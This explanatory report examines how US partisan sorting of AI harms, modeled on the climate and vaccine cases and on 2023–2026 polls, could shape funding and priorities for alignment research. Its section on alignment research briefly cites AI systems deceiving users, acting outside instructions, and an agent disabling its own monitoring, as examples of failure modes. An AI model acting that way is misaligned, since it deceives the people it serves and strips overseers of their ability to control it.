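# Partisan sorting of AI harms and its effect on alignment research priorities

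## What partisan sorting is and how it could reach alignment research

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to align with their political party. In the United States it has happened with issues such as abortion and climate change, and artificial intelligence is a newer case. Critics blame AI systems for discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and harm to children. Some researchers also warn of catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or permanent loss of human control, through misuse of AI or through AI systems themselves. If one of these harms becomes a single party's cause, it may attract money and researchers differently from a harm that both parties fear. That could matter for alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and on detecting when they do not.

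### Sorting, polarization and the partisan gap

In a hypothetical electorate of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 50 people in each party worry about some harm from AI. Some years later, 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans worry about it. The total is still 100, but party now predicts who worries. The partisan gap, meaning the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, has grown from 0 to 60 percentage points.

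Polarization is movement of opinion towards opposite extremes, and it can happen without partisan sorting. Suppose the same 200 people rate their worry about an AI harm from 0 to 10 in two different years. Half of each party answers 4 and the other half 6 in the first year, and later those answers move to 0 and 10. Opinion has polarized, but the partisan gap is still zero. A single poll that finds a gap is weak evidence of sorting, because the gap may have been there all along. Detecting sorting requires asking the same question at two different times.

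The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, calls sorting and polarization "logically independent" and argues that the American public has sorted without polarizing. He says the moderate middle is as large as it was in the 1970s but no longer has a home in either party. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that Fiorina's view, which confines polarization to officials and activists, is far from the consensus, and that several scholars have documented polarization among ordinary voters too. Sorting matters whichever of them is right because, according to Mason (2015), it has increased social polarization, which is the anger and bias that partisans feel towards the other side, as distinct from the distance between their policy views.

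The public can be slow to sort by party, as it was on abortion. In a national survey conducted since the 1970s, Americans have consistently said, on average, that a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion in about four of six listed circumstances. The two parties' convention delegates had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but Democrats and Republicans in the public separated only after 1992. Fiorina generalizes from cases like this that politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public follows. Some voters change their view to fit their party, fewer change party, and over decades younger voters replace older ones. If opinion on AI sorts as slowly, a dispute between politicians in 2026 could take years to appear in polls.

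### How an issue sorts

People learn where their party stands from elite cues, which are signals from politicians, parties or media figures. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the federal government to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order clarified where each party's factions stood. Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure this, and the cues since then have been mixed. In September 2026 Rothschild (2026) described Trump's approach in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* as "all-gas, no-brakes", other Republicans as more nuanced and Democrats as lacking a unified position.

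Some survey results look like responses to cues from party leaders. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Trump has declared that the country is in a race for global dominance in the technology. The match suggests that his words influenced the responses, but one survey cannot show that they did. Opinions of AI companies can be compared over time. According to Axios (2026), which publishes an annual ranking of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. This is sorting over time, but of feelings about a company rather than beliefs about a harm.

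Issue ownership, the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on a given issue, gives a party a reason to keep sending cues. Americans tend to trust Republicans on national security and crime, and Democrats on education and the environment. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that a party in power gives the issues it owns priority in lawmaking and spending, but does not perform better on them or offer more popular policies. If one party came to own AI safety, funding for it might depend on who won the last election.

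So far AI has no settled owner. The standard measure, which *Partisan Priorities* traces to the political scientist John Petrocik, is a survey question about which party would do a better job of handling the issue. Versions of it gave four different pictures in 2026:

- In April, Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error.
- In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reported had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, also within the margin. AI was the only issue in that poll on which they led.
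- Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.
- In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

How each pollster treats undecided respondents probably explains part of the spread. Only 3% of Fox's respondents did not pick one of the two parties, compared with 29% of Quinnipiac's. On AI, 16% of Quinnipiac's voters had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the poll's six other issues.

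People can also divide by party over a new issue because it resembles an old one. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that partisans take sides across whole policy domains rather than issue by issue. If so, opinion on an AI harm can sort by party without a campaign about that harm, as long as the harm looks like part of a domain where the parties already disagree. Algorithmic discrimination resembles the long dispute over civil rights, and misinformation resembles the dispute over who may police speech. Loss of control over a machine resembles nothing in the party platforms, so opinion on it should sort more slowly.

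A proposed remedy can affect whether people believe in the problem. Campbell and Kay gave Republicans and Democrats a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, together with a policy to address it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans accepted a rise of at least that size when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, and 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief. In a separate experiment on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of the crime when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay conclude in *Solution Aversion* (2014) only that the effect may account for part of Republican scepticism about environmental science. The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each,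 but they give a reason to expect that people will judge a risk from AI partly by whether the proposed remedy is federal regulation.

A remedy can also hurt an industry that one party counts as an ally. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans face this problem because their coalition includes both technology investors and Trump's populist base. Turning against AI would alienate the investors. Democrats have less to lose and can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big technology companies. Partisan triggers are features of a debate that set off party-line responses, such as how someone defines the problem or which remedy they propose.

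### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment researchers study failure modes, which are ways an AI system can go wrong, such as discriminating, deceiving its users or acting outside its instructions. They train models to avoid these failures, build tests that provoke them, or look inside models for signs of them. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, at universities, or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The companies pay their own teams, and governments fund their institutes and give grants to academics. Much of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* identifies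 it as the most influential institution in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

The definition of alignment doesn't settle which failures researchers should work on. A hiring system that marks down women against its developer's wishes is misaligned, and so is an agent that disables its own monitoring. People who work on the first kind of problem have often not called it alignment, because of a division that predates the current partisan dispute.

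### AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but it angered other researchers working to reduce harm from AI, who thought it dwelt on speculative dangers while companies were already doing damage. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) starts from this dispute and describes each side's caricature of the other. People in "AI ethics" supposedly care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, see the causes as social and dismiss talk of powerful AI as hype. Those in "AI safety" are supposedly concerned with human extinction, which they treat as a technical problem, and believe the hype.

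One of ethics researchers' main complaints is that work on existential risk diverts funds and talent from people whom AI is harming now. Some safety researchers deny that this imbalance exists. Another complaint is already somewhat partisan. Bristow and two colleagues report that ethics researchers have seen their concerns dismissed as politically one-sided "pet issues", but they withheld the reference, along with several others, because the topic is sensitive, so readers cannot trace the remark.

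They call the division a false binary but accept that there are real differences. The two groups disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, and therefore about how urgent the problem is, how to divide resources, and how strict regulation should be. They also come from different disciplines and weigh values differently. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who are worst off today. The case against the binary is that these differences do not divide people into two groups. Both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp, and there are other camps, such as open-source developers and security professionals.

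Bristow and colleagues also point out that both the political left and the political right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. In September 2024 they took this as a sign that the division was not yet entirely partisan, and warned that belief in the binary made it more likely to become so. The argument is persuasive about opinions but less so about budgets, since two researchers who agree on nearly everything can still compete for one grant. Bristow and colleagues recommend measuring whether the two fields actually take resources and attention from each other.

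### Six factions across two parties

By 2026, American AI politics clearly had more than two camps. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which takes part in these politics, so the labels come from a participant.

| Faction (Gage's label) | What it believes or does |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Expects abundance from AI; thinks regulation protects incumbents and helps China; wants one federal law in place of state laws. Funders include venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. |
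| AI Safety | Thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic; wants binding rules for frontier labs and support from both parties. Anthropic is a major funder. |
| AI Ethics | Concentrates on bias and discrimination; has influence but spends nothing on elections. |
| AI Populists | Object to who controls AI, not to the technology. Backers include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. |
| MAGA Populists | Voters and politicians in Trump's movement who distrust big technology companies, oppose data centres and worry about children. |
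| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills, not on campaigns. |

The factions use the word "safety" differently. In an earlier edition of the guide, *The AI Factions*, Gage notes that it means extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias to AI Ethics and child safety to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees the term as an excuse for rules that favour established firms. A poll question about "AI safety" may therefore measure several opinions at once.

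The factions also don't match the two parties. The sharpest conflict on the right is between the Tech Right and Trump's base over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a populist wing, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, that fears for workers, families and local communities and wants limits on children's access to chatbots. On those points, this wing is closer to the AI Populists than to the investors in its own coalition. The AI Safety faction is harder to place. Gage lists its rivalry with AI Ethics among the fights within the left but also describes the faction as seeking support from both parties, and it spent money on candidates from both in the 2026 midterms.

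### Three channels into research

Party politics could reach alignment research through money, what companies say, and researchers' own choice of topic. Money is the easiest to trace because grant records have dates and amounts, so a cut that follows a change of government is visible, and officials sometimes state the reason. A party in office controls federal grants and the budgets of government institutes, and it can cancel or redirect them. Private donors can replace the lost funding or withdraw theirs too. Where a field depends on a few large donors, one foundation's view of the political climate could affect a good deal of work.

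Companies have a motive to describe their work in terms the party in power will accept, because that party writes their regulations and buys their products. A company could drop "fairness" from its public documents but keep the same engineers on the same problem, or it could drop the work as well. Telling which has happened requires comparing what the company announces with what it tests and publishes.

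Choice of topic is the hardest to observe, because a doctoral student who avoids a subject that might mark them as partisan leaves no record of the paper they did not write. Counts of papers can show that research on one failure mode is growing relative to research on another, but changes in the models could explain that shift without any political cause. For example, researchers have much more unauthorized action to study in an agent with access to a company's files than in a chatbot that only answers questions. Stronger evidence of political influence would be researchers saying that they switched topics for political reasons, or a topic shrinking among scientists who depend on US federal grants while holding steady among those who do not.

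## Climate change and vaccines: two issues that sorted earlier

Climate change is the best-documented case of Americans' views on a scientific question sorting by party. Gallup has asked Americans the same questions about it since 1997, and an environmental group has scored members of Congress on their votes since 1970. Views on vaccines sorted later and in different circumstances. Fossil fuel companies stood to lose money if the public accepted climate science, whereas vaccine manufacturers gain when people in both parties trust vaccines.

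### Public opinion on climate

Around 1990 the parties nearly agreed about the environment. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, Democrats in the late 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say the country spent too little on protecting the environment. Support for more spending then grew faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. Over the next two decades Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly the same.

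Wanting more spending on the environment is different from believing that the planet is warming. Gallup has the longest series on that belief, based on a question about when the effects of global warming will begin. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) tracks, up to 2016, the share of respondents who say the effects have already begun. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* adds the figures for March 2026.

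| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) | All adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 | 48 |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 | 54 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 | 61 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 | 50 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 | 59 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 | 61 |

The national figure was 61% in both 2008 and 2026, but the gap between the parties grew by 20 points, so the total alone does not show the sorting. The gap also narrowed at times, falling from 41 points in 2010 to 25 in 2012 before widening again. Each poll reached only about 1,000 adults, so small changes from one year to the next mean little.

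The parties have moved even further apart on the cause of the warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed pollution from human activities. In 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62 points. Question wording accounts for some of that gap. Gallup contrasts human causes with natural ones, while Pew also offers the answers "no solid evidence of warming" and "not sure". The 2026 gap on Pew's version was 54 points, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026).

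The widest partisan gap is in views of news coverage. In 1997, Republicans were 10 points more likely than Democrats to say that news reports exaggerate the seriousness of global warming. In 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said so. This gap makes it hard for new evidence to narrow the other gaps, because most people learn about the evidence through news reports.

Even so, climate opinion has not sorted completely. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked the question in 2018. But 48% of Republicans under 30 said the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over, and 54% of all Republicans supported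 taking part in international efforts on climate change.

Views on climate change also vary with who is president. In 2022, under President Biden, 51% of Democrats expected the world's countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. By 2026, under Trump, 69% did. Gallup suggests that Trump's reversal of climate policy may explain why more Americans now think the news underestimates the problem. A partisan gap in any single year's poll, including one about AI, may therefore partly reflect reactions to the president at the time.

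### Votes in Congress

The League of Conservation Voters gives each member of Congress a score from 0 to 100, based mainly on how often they took the environmental side in votes the group selects. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, used these scores to trace the partisan divide from 1969 to 2016. In the first Congress the League scored, most members had mixed records. Democrats averaged higher, but many southern and western Democrats voted against the League, and a fair number of northeastern Republicans voted with it. By 2015–16, most members scored near 0 or 100. The influence of party on the scores had grown continuously since the late 1970s.

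One possible explanation for the divide is that the parties exchanged territory. Southerners made up 16% of Republicans in Congress in 1971–72 and 45% in 2015–16. Energy and mining jobs were once slightly more common in places represented by Democrats, but became three times as common in places represented by Republicans. Karol tested this explanation by comparing senators from different parties who represented the same state. They answer to the same voters, so their scores should have stayed close if constituents were driving the divide. Their scores instead drew apart about as much as the parties' scores did in the Senate as a whole, and more in a few Congresses, so the divide came mostly from the parties themselves.

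The scores since then have left little room for the gap to grow. In 2016, House Republicans averaged 5% and House Democrats 94%, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. In 2017, Senate Republicans averaged 1% and Senate Democrats 93%, and Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* counted 46 Republican senators who scored zero. Cama (2026), in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*, reports that 118 Democrats scored 100% for 2025.

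These numbers exaggerate the distance between the parties. The League of Conservation Voters' *2025 Scorecard Report* says the group rarely counts consensus votes because it wants votes that distinguish members from one another. The 2025 edition also counted votes on a voter registration bill and on confirming nominees the League considered anti-democratic. Scores built this way partly measure party loyalty. Karol's finding is more reliable than the raw averages because the choice of votes affects both senators from a state equally.

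Together with the polls, the scores also show that Congress divided on the environment before the public did, as it had on abortion. The parties in Congress drifted apart through the 1980s, while Republican and Democratic voters were converging on environmental spending.

### Heninger's account of two alliances

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, Jeffrey Heninger asks why the environment in particular became partisan, why this happened in the United States, and why it began around 1990. In a 2021 survey of 17 advanced economies, the American divide over changing one's way of life to limit climate change was almost twice as wide as any other country's. Seven countries had no significant divide, including France and South Korea, where politics is otherwise highly partisan. Heninger concludes that nothing in environmentalism or conservatism made the American outcome inevitable,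 and looks for the cause in decisions that particular people made.

Republicans and Democrats at first cooperated on environmental treaties. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and President Reagan praised it as a model of cooperation. In 1992, under the first President Bush, the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention without a recorded vote.

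Environmental groups and climate scientists then allied with Democrats in Congress. The central figure in this alliance was Al Gore, who had studied under an early climate scientist and led hearings on climate change as a congressman. Heninger faults the movement for never seriously looking for a Republican of similar standing. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies allied with conservative think tanks. In 1989, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. The first sceptical publication from a major conservative think tank appeared in 1991, but such publications became common only in 1996 and 1997. Most conservative think tanks therefore had no public position on the climate for several years, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some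 of them over.

Policy proposals strengthened both alliances. In 1993 the Clinton administration, with Gore as vice president, proposed a tax on energy. It would have taxed nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, and the administration kept adding exemptions to win support. Congress replaced it with a small petrol tax. Supporting the energy tax hurt some members in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years.

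In 1997, negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The Senate had already resolved unanimously to reject any such treaty, and President Clinton signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. His administration campaigned for it in the media, while conservative think tanks published far more sceptical material than before. Researchers who polled the public before and after the debate found no change in the overall share of people who worried about the climate or favoured action. But people were sorting by party. Over a few months, strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

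*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* found critical flaws in Heninger's report, and the reviewer would have rejected it for an academic conference. One weak point is the report's dating. Heninger places an abrupt change in the early 1990s and treats Reagan as a supporter of environmental protection. Karol dates the divide in Congress from the late 1970s and names Reagan as the key figure in defining it, because he sided with a western movement that wanted more development. Both accounts can be true, since Reagan backed a treaty on ozone while opposing regulation in the American West, and Heninger's date fits the public better than it fits Congress.

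A larger problem is that evidence from other countries may not apply to the United States. France shows that a rich democracy can avoid sorting, but American environmentalists might not have avoided it by choosing different allies when the Republican Party was turning against regulation in general. Heninger also admits that he does not know whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. His history is most useful for showing that an alliance with one party came first, followed by a costly proposal and then a public fight.

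Karol adds that reformers may instead win over both parties and settle the question, or that a new issue may divide each party internally for decades, as the prohibition of alcohol did until the country repealed it in 1933.

### Whose cues moved Republicans?

The best-known explanation of Republican doubt about climate change is that industry and its allies misled the public. Dunlap and colleagues, who take this view, describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, business groups, think tanks, conservative media and a few scientists. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, joined it after Barack Obama's election in 2008.

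*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found that climate scepticism among Republicans rose and fell with cues from party elites, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They then used software to measure news coverage over the same years, including messages from politicians of each party. To check whether the cues were a cause, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it.

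*Unbalanced*, an essay published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, explains why Democratic messages could have mattered so much. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories, and their messages were mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. People and groups who denied climate change featured in no more than a quarter of articles between 1984 and 2014. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Al Gore featured in more than half of Fox News stories on the subject. On this evidence, Republican voters could learn their party's position mainly by seeing that Democrats supported climate action.

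The evidence is good but does not fully rule out the industry explanation. Cues that come before a change in opinion may not have caused it. The sharpest Republican drop in the Gallup series, from 42% to 29%, came between 2008 and 2010, when a Democratic president was promoting climate legislation, the countermovement was campaigning hard against him, and the economy was in recession. Because all three pressures rose together, it is hard to separate their effects using a time series. Merkley and Stecula allow that the denial campaign may have had an important influence on Republican politicians. If so, industry could still have influenced voters indirectly, through what those politicians did and did not say.

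Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, approached the problem by comparing climate change with another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change. On evolution, following the news made no difference. Three further comparisons point to political messages as the reason:

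- In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it.
- The United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief.
- A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution.

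Attentive conservatives became hostile to climate scientists only as they learned what their side thought. Tesler's experiment focuses on leaders people trust, and Merkley and Stecula's on leaders people dislike, but in both, voters were reacting to politicians rather than to the science.

Overall public concern about climate change follows a similar pattern. Across 74 surveys taken between 2002 and 2013, it varied with cues from political elites, the work of advocacy groups, the weather and the economy. Giving the public scientific information had no effect. The surveys yield only about 50 quarterly readings, too few to establish cause.

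### Vaccines

Partisan differences over vaccines grew substantially during the 2010s. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that Republicans and Democrats process information differently, so Republicans more readily believe false claims about vaccines. The other is that they process it the same way but hear different things from their leaders.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint posted in August, tests these explanations against each other in an experiment. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They recruited US adults using quotas to match the population on chosen characteristics, then randomly divided them into groups. One group read information about a new vaccine, and another read misinformation about it. The rest read the misinformation and then a correction attributed to either Democratic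 or Republican leaders.

The misinformation made people see the vaccine as more harmful, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. If Republicans were more susceptible to false claims, the misinformation should have had a larger effect on them than on Democrats. The corrections worked only when they came from a person's own party, and they worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers conclude that the national divide comes less from how each side thinks than from years of messages from party leaders.

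That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and a single exposure to one false claim is a poor approximation of years of such claims. The result about corrections is more direct, and milder than the climate finding. Republicans in Merkley and Stecula's experiment moved away from a Democratic message, whereas in the vaccine experiment a correction from the other party did not reduce the perceived harm.

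Climate change and vaccines sorted by party even though much of the news coverage conveyed the scientific consensus. According to *Unbalanced*, almost 60% of relevant coverage of the two issues carried messages from experts who agreed with the consensus, compared with about 30% for genetically modified food and under 10% for nuclear power.

The public seems to have taken about a decade to sort by party on both issues. On climate, the partisan gap in Gallup's main series grew from 4 points in 1997 to 34 in 2008, and vaccine attitudes diverged over the 2010s. The triggers are easier to identify for climate, where a tax proposal and a treaty gave Republicans something specific to oppose.

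The two cases differ most in the role of industry. Fossil fuel companies funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science, while vaccine manufacturers had no motive to undermine trust in vaccines. An industry that profits from public doubt can help an issue sort along party lines, but the vaccine case suggests that sorting can happen without one. AI doesn't closely resemble either case. AI companies resist some regulation, as fossil fuel companies did, but some also warn that their own products are dangerous, and money from the AI industry funds political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation.

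### Money for research

Climate research had budget trouble before the issue became partisan. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, which wanted to shrink the Department of Energy, cut a new centre for climate research. Al Gore led hearings against the cuts, and the government partly reversed them. Climate policy still had support in both parties, so a general wish for smaller government explains the cuts better than hostility to the subject does.

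George W. Bush also cut funding for climate science after taking office in 2001, and announced that the United States would not meet its obligations under the Kyoto Protocol. By then Republicans and Democrats in Congress were far apart on the environment, and the gap among the public had reached 12 points. Bush's cut fits much better than Reagan's with the idea that research funding depends on which party is in power. But both Republican presidents cut climate spending, Reagan before the public had sorted and Bush after it had begun to, and two cases are too few to show how much sorting contributed to the second cut.

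In 2025 Congress cut the Department of Energy's programmes for energy efficiency and renewable energy, according to the League of Conservation Voters, which campaigned against the cuts. Over the same period the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. These are mostly policy reversals, so they show how much a change of government can alter policy once an issue has sorted, but they are weaker evidence about which scientific questions lose funding.

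Isolating the effect of sorting requires comparing budgets within the same agency. If an administration cuts climate research by half and leaves neighbouring fields alone, it has probably singled out climate research for political reasons. It has not done so if it cuts every field, including climate research, by a fifth. The same comparison would work for AI, for instance between grants to study algorithmic discrimination and grants to study algorithmic reliability.

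### Did polarization stall climate policy?

People who want AI safety to stay out of party politics often cite climate change as a warning. They assume that polarization is what held climate policy back, which nobody has demonstrated.

Some evidence counts against blaming partisan sorting for the failure of climate policy. The Senate unanimously opposed the terms of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, when Republicans and Democrats among the public were 4 points apart on whether warming had begun. Senators of both parties objected to a treaty that exempted developing countries, and they would presumably have done so in a less partisan country too. Many other countries have no partisan gap on climate and have still struggled to carry out their climate policies. Dunlap and colleagues list several explanations that others have given for the failure of climate legislation under Obama, including polarization,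 the recession, the administration's initial failure to make the bill a priority, and environmental groups' decision to work with company executives instead of building a popular movement.

Karol, however, points out that even in a polarized Congress one party rarely passes a major law alone. Heninger adds that as partisanship rose in the 1990s and 2000s, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws and presidents kept undoing each other's decisions. But Congress became more divided about most things in those years, so we can infer little about the environment in particular from this correlation.

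There is better evidence that sorting makes policy unstable. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, and Republicans rolled them back in 2025. A policy that only one party supports is likely to be reversed when the other party wins power. Research may suffer more from this than regulation does, because a project that loses its funding for four years also loses its staff, who may not return when the funding is restored.

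Polarization also matters less when a problem can be solved without the government. If clean energy becomes the cheapest option, companies will build it whichever party is in office. Similarly, if alignment methods are cheap and make AI products better, frontier labs will adopt them without a subsidy or a law. Polarization would do the most damage if alignment proved expensive and needed public money or binding rules, as cutting emissions did for most of the history of climate policy.

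### What to look for in AI

Climate and vaccines suggest several patterns that the evidence on AI could confirm or contradict.

1. Politicians should divide years before the public does. A harm on which voters split while their leaders still agreed would count against this.

2. If leaders are the cause, the gap should be widest among people who follow political news. A gap that is just as wide among people who ignore politics would be closer to the case of evolution, and would have to come from somewhere else, such as religion or personal experience.

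3. One party's enthusiasm may be enough. Republicans could become sceptical of an AI harm because prominent Democrats keep talking about it, even if Republican leaders say little. The same should hold with the parties reversed.

4. Gaps should widen when someone proposes an expensive remedy, more than when someone issues a warning. Scientists had been warning about the climate for years before the energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol. Campbell and Kay's experiments point the same way.

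5. Federal grants should follow control of the agencies, with sorted topics losing more than unsorted ones when the government changes hands. Reagan's cut to climate research is the reason to insist on the second half of that prediction, since a new administration can cut a field that has not sorted at all.

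## What polls show about each AI harm

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

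An Economist/YouGov poll in September 2026 had very different results. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said that AI's risks were very serious, a gap of 24 points between the two parties.

### Why these polls do not form a trend

Pew and YouGov ask different questions, so the figures of minus 13, 1 and 24 can't be read as a single trend. Pew asks about the balance between concern and excitement, while YouGov asks how serious the risks are. A Democrat who enjoys using AI but also fears it could answer "equally concerned and excited" to Pew and "very serious" to YouGov. The pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. YouGov reports independents separately, so its party groups are more committed,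 which tends to widen the gap between them.

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that AI is worrying but disagree about how worrying it is, so counting only the strongest answers also widens the partisan gap. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone survey, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap when it counted everyone who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, with 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans in that group. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the parties can't differ much.

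Independents tend to answer more like Democrats than like Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 42% of independents were very concerned, which put them 7 points from Democrats and 14 from Republicans. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably. Republicans differ from both groups because fewer of them feel strongly.

Even Pew's trend is hard to interpret. Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5 between its 2023 and 2025 surveys, a period in which a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. Opinion on climate change shifts with the president's party in much the same way. But Democratic concern had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under Joe Biden, so the change of president explains only part of the shift.

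### Harm by harm

Few pollsters ask members of both parties about a full list of AI harms in one survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) comes closest, covering jobs, misinformation, children and the use of AI to screen applicants. On catastrophe, YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

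| Harm | Answer counted | Poll and sample | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| General | Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| General | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026, at least 1,401 people | 53 | 29 | 24 |
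| Jobs | AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| Misinformation | Very concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information | Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025, 1,562 adults | 77 | 57 | 20 |
| Discrimination (indirect) | Not comfortable with AI screening job applications | Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025, 1,562 adults | 71 | 61 | 10 |
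| Children | Very concerned that AI will weaken the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves | Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025, 1,562 adults | 53 | 59 | −6 |
| Human survival | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, US adults | 46 | 37 | 9 |

Republicans and Democrats disagree mostly about whether AI will affect jobs much. Only 10% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats expected AI to create more jobs, but 24% and 12% expected it to make little difference. People were far less worried about their own jobs. Among employed adults, 26% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 16% and 31% a year earlier. Each survey included only about 800 workers, so much of that change could be chance.

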